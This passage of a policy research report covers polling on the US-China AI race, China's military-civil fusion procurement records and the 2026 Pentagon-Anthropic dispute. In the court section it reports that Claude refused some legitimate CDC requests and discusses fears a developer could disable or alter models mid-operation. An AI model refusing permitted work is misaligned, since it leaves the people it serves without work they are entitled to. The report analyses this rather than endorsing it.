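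Public support for using autonomous weapons may depend less on who the enemy is than on whether other countries already have the weapons. In an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*) found no significant difference in support between people told the opponent was a terrorist group and those told it was an aggressive state.

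### How much Americans want to win the race

Americans can look eager to win an AI race or fairly indifferent, depending on how pollsters ask the question and group the answers. In June 2026, 43 percent of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A year earlier, the think tank RAND had asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher, according to its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND answered "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public saw AI as a must-win contest.

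The two results are closer than they look. Pew's figure rises to 77 percent if it includes people who called American leadership "somewhat" important. A score of 6 is just above the middle of RAND's scale, and counting only scores of 8 or higher lowers RAND's figure to about 57 percent. RAND also described the top score as "critical to U.S. national interest", which may have encouraged high ratings. The two surveys therefore do not show that Americans became less interested in leading.

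Believing that America is behind doesn't seem to explain why people want it to lead. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. China was put ahead by 43 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans, but only 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Women differed from men in the same way. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about China leading. RAND suggests that this worry comes from people's general view of China and not from fears about AI.

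*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI safety rules even if America might lose its lead over China. Among Republicans, too, more people wanted regulation than opposed it. Yet in a March 2025 survey by the same firm, a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Many people evidently want both safety rules and the lead, and rank them only when asked to choose.

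People who rate each goal separately put them in a similar order. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. About 80 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. TIME reported that an earlier poll found most voters in both parties were skeptical of racing China without rules at home.

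Race language has some effect on support for limiting AI. The conservative America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Support weakened when the pollsters raised the possibility of China becoming the world leader, though those who favored rapid development remained a minority.

Some of these polls come from groups with an interest in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which guardrails on AI were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned that poll. Forced-choice questions can also mislead, because people who doubt that rules would slow America down can choose the rules without feeling that they are giving anything up. People might answer differently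 if the question described a specific Chinese military advantage.

### Geopolitical views and military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured how far people's views of other countries explain their support for military AI. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their support for six military uses of AI from 1 to 7, ranging from the analysis of satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating in the United Kingdom was the only one below the middle of the scale.

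The researchers then estimated how much support changed with each attitude while holding the others constant. Support rose by 0.45 points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of belief in AI's benefits, and by 0.17 for each point of hawkishness, or willingness to use military force. Trust in China, Russia and the United States, taken together, had almost no effect (-0.02).

Trust in particular countries mattered in some places, but not much. In Germany, support fell by 0.04 points for each extra point of trust in Russia. Two Germans at opposite ends of the trust scale, six points apart, would differ in support by about 0.24 points if they agreed on everything else. Two people equally far apart on the benefits of AI would differ by 2.7 points. Trust in Russia had a similar effect in Finland, Italy and Spain. Trust in China had no clear effect anywhere, including the United States and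 Taiwan, where a theory of external threat would most strongly predict one.

Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people within the same country. Differences in attitudes such as hawkishness and optimism about AI accounted for nearly half of the variation between countries.

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents may think their own country needs a dangerous technology if others are already developing it. But the risk questions covered job losses, manipulation of voters, loss of control and human survival, and none mentioned a foreign power. Respondents may instead have rated both benefits and risks highly because they think AI is important.

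### Who should control the companies

Most of these studies measure support for weapons, spending, safety rules or data sharing. Someone may strongly support military AI and still think the companies should decide what to sell. Few researchers have asked the public whether the government should direct AI companies, and none of the experiments above tested whether a warning about China changes people's answers.

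RAND's survey comes closest to linking fear of China with views on control. RAND asked people whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Among those who chose some form of management, more than half preferred a multinational partnership or one between government and companies.

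Sargent and colleagues estimated how each answer varied with concern about Chinese leadership in AI. The coefficient for the US government was 0.135, so each extra point of concern on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the government over "none of the above" by *e*^0.135, or about 1.14. The coefficient for private companies was 0.108, which multiplied the odds by about 1.11. People who feared China more were more likely to trust both American institutions, with only a small difference between the two. The data show only an association, but they give little reason to think that fear of China makes Americans want the state to take over from companies.

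*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) compared support for government and company authority more directly, in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented policies that differed at random in three features: whether the policy put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies had authority, and whether the rules were national or international. This design made it possible to measure each feature's effect separately.

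Safety had by far the largest effect on which policy people chose. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first, while the preference for government authority was about a quarter as large. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People favored government authority over AI used in policing and war but were undecided about AI used at work. These answers concern who makes the rules, and a person who wants the government to regulate military AI may still object to the government forcing a company to supply it.

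The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led American pollsters to ask about government compulsion of AI companies. The main results are in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, commissioned its poll from Morning Consult. Demand Progress, which campaigns against government surveillance, used the polling firm Data for Progress.

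| Poll | What people had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 1,976 adults, February 2026 | Whether companies may restrict uses of their AI or must give the military full access | 53% for restrictions, 29% for full access |
| ITIF, same poll | Whether to use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 45% against, 35% in favor |
| Change Research, 1,541 registered voters, March 2026 | Whether the company or the military should decide, or the two should compromise | 42% company, 23% compromise, 17% military |
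| Demand Progress, 1,251 likely voters, March 2026 | Whether the government should be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations | 53% said it should not |

In all these polls, more people opposed compulsion than supported it, although support varied with the wording. Only 17 percent backed the military when the question included a compromise option, while 35 percent accepted emergency laws in a question without one.

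Party loyalty explains the answers better than fear of foreign countries. In ITIF's poll, 55 percent of both Democrats and Republicans were very concerned about other nations using AI militarily against the United States. Yet Republicans supported using emergency laws by 54 to 29 percent, while Democrats opposed it by 57 to 28 percent. Change Research also described the Anthropic dispute and named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14 percent, and Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78 to 4 percent. The parties might have reacted differently if a Democratic administration had made the demand.

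Public ownership can be popular for reasons unrelated to foreign threats. In one survey, 69 percent supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The survey came out during a wave of technology layoffs, and the fund would mainly share AI's profits. Press reports differ on whether the respondents were Americans in general or only employees.

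A study planned for the United States and China may fill part of the gap. For its pilot, reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu described a technology to 199 Americans and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The average answer was about 3, and people wanted less encouragement for foreign-owned technology, by about 0.6 points. The pilot was very small, and it tested attitudes to foreign products, not to control of domestic companies. A better test would tell some people about a Chinese advance in AI, tell others nothing, and ask both groups whether the government may order an American company to change or withdraw a product.

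### How opinion constrains leaders in the two systems

American voters can punish leaders for their AI policy, but only if they care enough about it to change their vote. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67 percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. But in February, 56 percent of respondents to ITIF's survey had heard little or nothing about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Officials can often ignore majority opinion when few people are paying attention.

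The administration may also have cared more about its supporters than about the wider public. In ITIF's poll, 47 percent of adults called penalizing Anthropic government overreach and 29 percent called it necessary for national security. The Pentagon penalized the company anyway. This counts against the prediction that officials drop exceptional measures when their audience rejects them, if the relevant audience was the whole public. But most Republican voters supported Hegseth by March, so the prediction could still hold if they were the audience.

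China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, so they lose no votes when they control a company in ways the public dislikes. They still have reason to watch public opinion, because they fear unrest and want people to use Chinese AI and help Chinese companies. The data-sharing experiment suggests that reminders of American hostility can make people more willing to help these companies. But a government that has stirred up anger at a rival may later find it harder to compromise without looking weak.

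Survey answers from China are also harder to interpret. The state influences what people read about AI and the United States, and some respondents may avoid criticizing the government even in an anonymous survey. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents preferred government authority and national rules, which is close to their government's policy. This could mean that the policy is popular, that official messages have shaped opinion, or that people gave a safe answer.

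Some Chinese opinion is undecided. In a survey of students in China, 31 percent thought the government should regulate AI, 6 percent thought it should not, and more than 60 percent took neither side. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, nevertheless calls this strong support for regulation.

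## Contract records: what military-civil fusion has achieved in China

American officials often treat military-civil fusion as a reason to suspect any Chinese technology company of working for China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Contract records are better than official texts for testing this suspicion because they list the companies and universities that sold technology to the PLA, and often the price.

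### From Deng to Xi

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the arms industry with the civilian economy for almost fifty years. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, to help the economy and to make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he set up and chaired a central commission to run it. Deng wanted arms makers to serve the civilian economy, but Xi also wants civilian companies and universities to serve the armed forces, so that the PLA can match and eventually surpass the American military.

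Octavian Report's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Explained* credits the commission with real enforcement power. But the commission relied on ministries, provinces and state companies to carry out its plans, and the arms makers had little to gain from new competitors.

The United States later began citing military-civil fusion as grounds for sanctions and visa refusals, and Chinese officials used the term less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but think the policy's aims have not changed. Asia Times reports that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention fusion by name but uses other phrases for similar aims, and suggests that Beijing may want to remove a source of friction with the United States.

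### How a civilian company becomes a military supplier

To qualify for military work, a company may need a secrecy clearance, approval as an equipment contractor, and a license to develop or make weapons, depending on the job. In 2018 the authorities made qualifying easier by cutting the list of products that need a weapons license from 755 items to 285.

The PLA posts many of its requests online for companies to bid on. It then publishes an award notice that names the winner and up to three bidders, and usually gives the price. Some notices instead announce a purchase from a single supplier without competition. Buyers and sellers also meet at industry forums. The camera maker Hikvision, which reportedly supplied the PLA's procurement department until 2015, discussed its fusion work at a forum hosted by a state aerospace group, according to The Diplomat (2021).

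Central and local governments run funds that use state and private capital to buy shares in companies whose products have military uses. Companies and universities also sign research agreements or set up joint laboratories with arms makers. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups. In 2018 Baidu opened a joint laboratory for command and control technology with an institute of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics.

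Common technical standards are meant to lower the cost of serving both the civilian and military markets. If the PLA accepts a civilian drone's data format, the maker can sell the PLA the same model. Otherwise the maker has to design a separate version for a buyer that may order only a few.

Licenses keep unqualified companies out of military work, while tenders, funds, laboratories and standards make that work easier or more profitable. None of these lets an official order an unwilling company to take part.

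### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched procurement documents for Chinese keywords, then checked the titles of the results against longer keyword lists and had a language model judge whether each purchase involved AI. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

The study used a broad definition of AI that included drones, virtual reality, data processing and hardware that might run AI, as well as language and vision models. The title keywords included words as general as "server" and "experiment". The study is therefore a better guide to the PLA's purchases of digital and autonomous technology in general than to its purchases of AI models.

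The notices listed 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at organizations that had won at least two. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, they had 338 organizations, which they sorted by what each reported about itself. They classed companies that reported state ownership as state-owned enterprises and other companies as nontraditional vendors. The research institutions are mostly universities.

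| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate based on their average contract value and the share of their notices that gave no price.

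Nontraditional vendors won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. State-owned enterprises received more than 60 percent of the money, and over half of that went to their own research institutes and laboratories. CETC alone won 90 contracts. About half of the contracts won by research institutions went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defense because of their close military ties.

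The true share of nontraditional vendors may be higher, because the researchers did not classify the roughly 1,200 organizations that won only one contract. These organizations account for more than 40 percent of the notices. Three-quarters of the organizations with two to nine contracts were nontraditional vendors. If the same is true of those with one contract, nontraditional vendors won about 60 percent of all contracts.

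A nontraditional vendor can have close ties to the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. The company sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were behind the group that then took it over.

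McFaul and colleagues think China may have brought some competition into an inefficient arms industry. They point out that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as state-owned enterprises (63 percent). This comparison is weak because it covers only organizations that had won at least twice, which leaves out the 2,229 bidders that won nothing. If most of those were private companies, the real success rate of private bidders was far below 61 percent. The comparison can also miss losing bids, because the notices name only the leading bidders for each contract.

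The contract sums are small for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract.

### What the PLA asks for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied an earlier stage of the process, the requests that the PLA publishes before it chooses a supplier. They collected more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and read many themselves.

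The PLA wanted software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, to track ships by combining data from many sensors, and to recognize submarines by their sound. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests concerned the sea and space, where American forces are strong. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) had told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the policy might matter most in fields such as space, the deep seas, robotics and AI. The requests suggest that fear of American power shapes what the PLA wants to buy, but they do not show that this fear leads the state to control the sellers.

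Other requests had more to do with security at home, which shows that military purchases can also serve regime security. The PLA asked for portable equipment for making deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) for use in Tibet. It also wanted tools to recover deleted data from phones, scan social media posts and detect software that gets around internet censorship. Some of these tools may be for monitoring soldiers rather than the public.

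Most requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The PLA described sensitive needs in surprising detail, probably to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry, even though foreign analysts can read the requests too. It would have less reason to take that risk if it could simply order private developers to help.

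The PLA also asked for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, despite Xi's calls for self-reliance. Outsiders cannot check the quotations from these requests, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the references. The requests do not show whether anyone delivered a system that worked.

### DeepSeek's models in military tenders

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from late 2025, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province that sells computing equipment built around Huawei chips and is eligible for classified work. Jamestown infers that traditional suppliers could not meet the PLA's demand, but 100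 Trust may have offered a lower price or faster delivery. Dozens of documents is also a small number for a procurement site that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

Chinese military researchers disagree about the models. Supporters like that they need less computing power and can run on Chinese chips. Critics at an army academy object that the R1 model is too large for small autonomous vehicles, while the more compact V3 reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Defense research institutes have also complained that the tests used too few samples.

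These tenders are better evidence of the PLA's interest in DeepSeek's models than of the company's willingness to help. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so 100 Trust could install them for the PLA without DeepSeek's consent. The Pentagon could not do the same with Anthropic's models, which are not released for download. A government gains less from controlling a developer that publishes its models, because it can use them anyway, though it might still want control over what the company builds next.

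### Obstacles for private suppliers

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai wrote in Defense One (2021) that earlier efforts to bring private companies into Chinese defense work had "at best, limited success". Kania had also pointed to the "inefficiencies and weaknesses" of military-civil fusion in an article posted by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank.

A company needs clearance before it can see the details of classified work, so it may have to pay for secure premises and have its staff vetted before it knows whether it will win a contract. Licensing adds further delay. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read also required bidders to have operated for at least three years. Under that rule, DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have bid for work based on its own models.

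State arms makers have further advantages. Only they could compete to supply most major weapons, and the PLA usually chose a supplier without open bidding. Traditional contracts paid their costs plus a 5 percent profit, so an arms maker that cut its costs also cut its profit. McFaul and colleagues found that these companies are still shielded from competition for major weapons.

Large civilian companies have little financial reason to seek military work. Alibaba's revenue is more than $130 billion a year, while all the contracts with disclosed prices in the CSET study totaled about half a billion dollars over two years. Military work can also cost a company foreign customers. Small companies may have more to gain. According to McFaul and colleagues, military contracts can be more profitable than civilian sales, and registered suppliers get subsidies and prestige. A company that does well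 on a public contract may also win others that the PLA never advertises. These incentives help explain why at least 208 of the 243 nontraditional vendors had less than $10 million in registered capital, the money that shareholders have committed to invest.

Private participation has grown, but the available figures do not form a consistent series. Chinese officials said in 2016 that more than 1,000 private companies held licenses for weapons work, over twice as many as in 2010. Later license counts are hard to compare with these because fewer products now need a license. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors in the CSET study were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion, but those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies generally. The number of AI-related award notices rose about 20 percent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249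 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues do not break this growth down by type of supplier, and they say it is unclear whether fusion caused the trends they found. A stronger test would compare private companies' share of contracts before and after a change in the licensing rules, with products whose rules did not change as a control group.

### Command or procurement

Some observers believe that military-civil fusion lets the Chinese state command private AI companies. Others think the PLA mostly buys from companies that want its business. If the PLA could command any company, it would presumably turn first to the best AI developers, and it would not need to advertise or offer generous profits. If it mostly buys, its private suppliers should be companies that would find a $170,000 contract worth having.

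The award notices fit procurement better than state control. The nontraditional vendors that McFaul and colleagues profile make drones, satellite software, combat simulations and speech tools. None is a leading developer of general AI models, although iFlytek Digital has close ties to a large AI company. Only five of the 331 organizations with a known headquarters are based in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

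Award notices would look much the same even if the state also commanded companies in secret. They record purchases, mostly from companies that chose to bid. If officials ordered a cloud company to open its systems to the PLA, they would have no reason to publish a tender. The CSET data contain no classified contracts, and more than a quarter of the notices give no price. The PLA publishes a notice when it chooses a supplier, before anyone knows whether the system will work. The notices also do not show whether the winner felt free to refuse or which companies declined to bid.

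The records therefore establish only a minimum level of private involvement. Chinese officials have considerable legal powers in reserve, including the 2017 intelligence law and a 2010 defense mobilization law that lets the state requisition civilian property in a war or emergency. They also have influence inside many companies through party branches and small shareholdings. A contract notice would look the same whether a company bid because the work pays or because it expected trouble if it stayed away.

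A state that buys AI from companies in peacetime could still command them in a crisis. The Pentagon also buys AI from private companies, so purchases alone do not set the Chinese system apart. The most revealing evidence would be a record of how officials responded to a Chinese developer that openly refused military work, as Anthropic did in the United States.

### Alibaba, Baidu and the American list

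The US government says that leading Chinese AI developers do help the PLA. In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to list companies that the Chinese military or security forces directly control, along with companies that contribute to China's defense industry. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added 65 entities to the resulting list, known as 1260H, and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The additions included Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent had been on the list since 2025, Fortune (2026) reported.

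The list bars companies from Pentagon contracts but imposes no direct sanctions. From 2027 the restrictions should also cover listed companies' products that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers.

A company can be on the list without having sold anything to the PLA. The Pentagon said it included Alibaba because of the company's affiliation with China's industry ministry and the commission for state-owned assets, according to China Money Network's *Alibaba Sues U.S. Government to Remove It from ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). The industry ministry oversees the Seven Sons universities, so a connection with it could matter. But it also regulates telecommunications and the internet, so every large Chinese internet company has to deal with it.

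Diplomacy may also affect which companies are on the list and when they are added. In February the Pentagon posted a version that included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation. Asia Times attributes the withdrawal to concerns about diplomatic timing. If that is right, the date a company joins the list is weak evidence of when the case against it became convincing.

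In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that made a more serious accusation. According to Asia Times, the memo alleged that Alibaba had given the PLA access to customers' IP addresses and payment records, and that its employees had passed on AI services and knowledge of unpatched software flaws. Award notices would probably not reveal help of this kind. But the memo relied on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and Alibaba called the accusations a malicious publicity campaign.

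Past American claims about military-civil fusion are a reason for caution. According to Kania and Laskai, the first Trump administration called TikTok an "active" participant in fusion when it tried to ban the app, but could produce little evidence of harm to national security. They also note that Chinese companies have several times obtained sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military, so the suspicion has some basis.

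The Cairo Review essay claims that there is no evidence of deep military involvement by Chinese AI developers. This is defensible if "deep" means close, continuing work that the public can verify. However, Baidu's laboratory with CETC and the PLA's tenders for tools based on DeepSeek's models are evidence of some connection. The public record shows that the PLA wants the leading developers' technology and can get some of it through other companies, but not that the military directs the developers.

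Being on the list could draw companies closer to the PLA, because a company that has already lost American business has less to lose by selling to the Chinese military. Alibaba is trying to get off the list. It told Global Times that it was not part of any fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026), and it sued the Pentagon in June, arguing that the designation had "no basis in fact or law" (Associated Press, *Alibaba sues the U.S. Defense Department*, 2026).

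In October a federal judge sided with Alibaba on a related restriction, ruling that the government could not deny companies Pentagon contracts merely because they use lobbying firms that also represent Alibaba, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether Alibaba belongs on the list. If a court takes up that question, the Pentagon may have to defend its evidence in more detail than it has given the public.

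## Case reports from the United States: military contracts, export orders and voluntary accords

American court files show what officials told Anthropic, a developer that refused military terms, and what they wrote about it afterwards. Chinese award notices lack this kind of evidence. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon went much further than Washington's first use of emergency powers on AI companies, which only asked them for information.

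### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden based the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 only on the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. Developers had to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

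The officials who wrote the order worried that models might escape human control, or help people make biological or nuclear weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks. None of these dangers requires a hostile state. The leading developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks, so complying added little burden. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so party politics explains it better than any fall in perceived threat.

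### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 it also made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed the government's emails and memos in detail.

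Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

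On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have weakened his position with every other supplier. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a company should not add further limits. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions but wanted to decide which uses its product was fit for.

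The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made the disagreement worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that a question from one of its executives about a military operation made him doubt whether the software would keep working when needed. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that he had no objection to the use.

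### The February threats and the designation

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin found the threats hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential. They are easier to reconcile if Hegseth worried about depending on a supplier that could refuse, since the first threat would end the dependence and the second would end the supplier's freedom to refuse.

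The Defense Production Act might not have enabled Hegseth to obtain Claude without the two restrictions. It lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but Commerce Department rules allow a company to turn down an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that it sold no unrestricted version of Claude. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court considered the question.

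Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth gave the military up to six months to replace Claude. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, was reportedly running Claude at the time.

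Michael wrote the official justification, a four-page memo on the risk, on March 2, one business day after the announcements. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war, that the company wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. Pentagon rules assigned such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

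OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Why two courts ruled differently

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Congress passed one in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's most sensitive systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to federal agencies generally. Both let officials exclude a supplier, but they define the risk differently:

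| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product |
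| Where a company can sue | Federal trial courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Lin ruled under the 2010 law. She suspended the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott on March 26, and decided the case for Anthropic on August 27. She interpreted the law as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and did not consider a company that openly insists on contract terms an adversary. The government also had trouble explaining how Anthropic could commit sabotage. Once the Pentagon has a Claude model on its own systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger of future updates.

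The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic could not access models already in use, but the court did not consider this decisive because the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would also shape.

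Lin gives a less alarming account of one such refusal. In 2025 Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security work. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, the incident shows that a developer's safety training can block legitimate government work even when the developer intends no harm, which is the risk the majority had in mind.

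Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should also refer to deceptive, subversive acts. If it covers honest contract terms, any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

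The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. Bot Mutiny notes that the D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 definition. MLex (2026) reports that the Pentagon itself had argued that its two actions differed in legal authority, scope and procedure.

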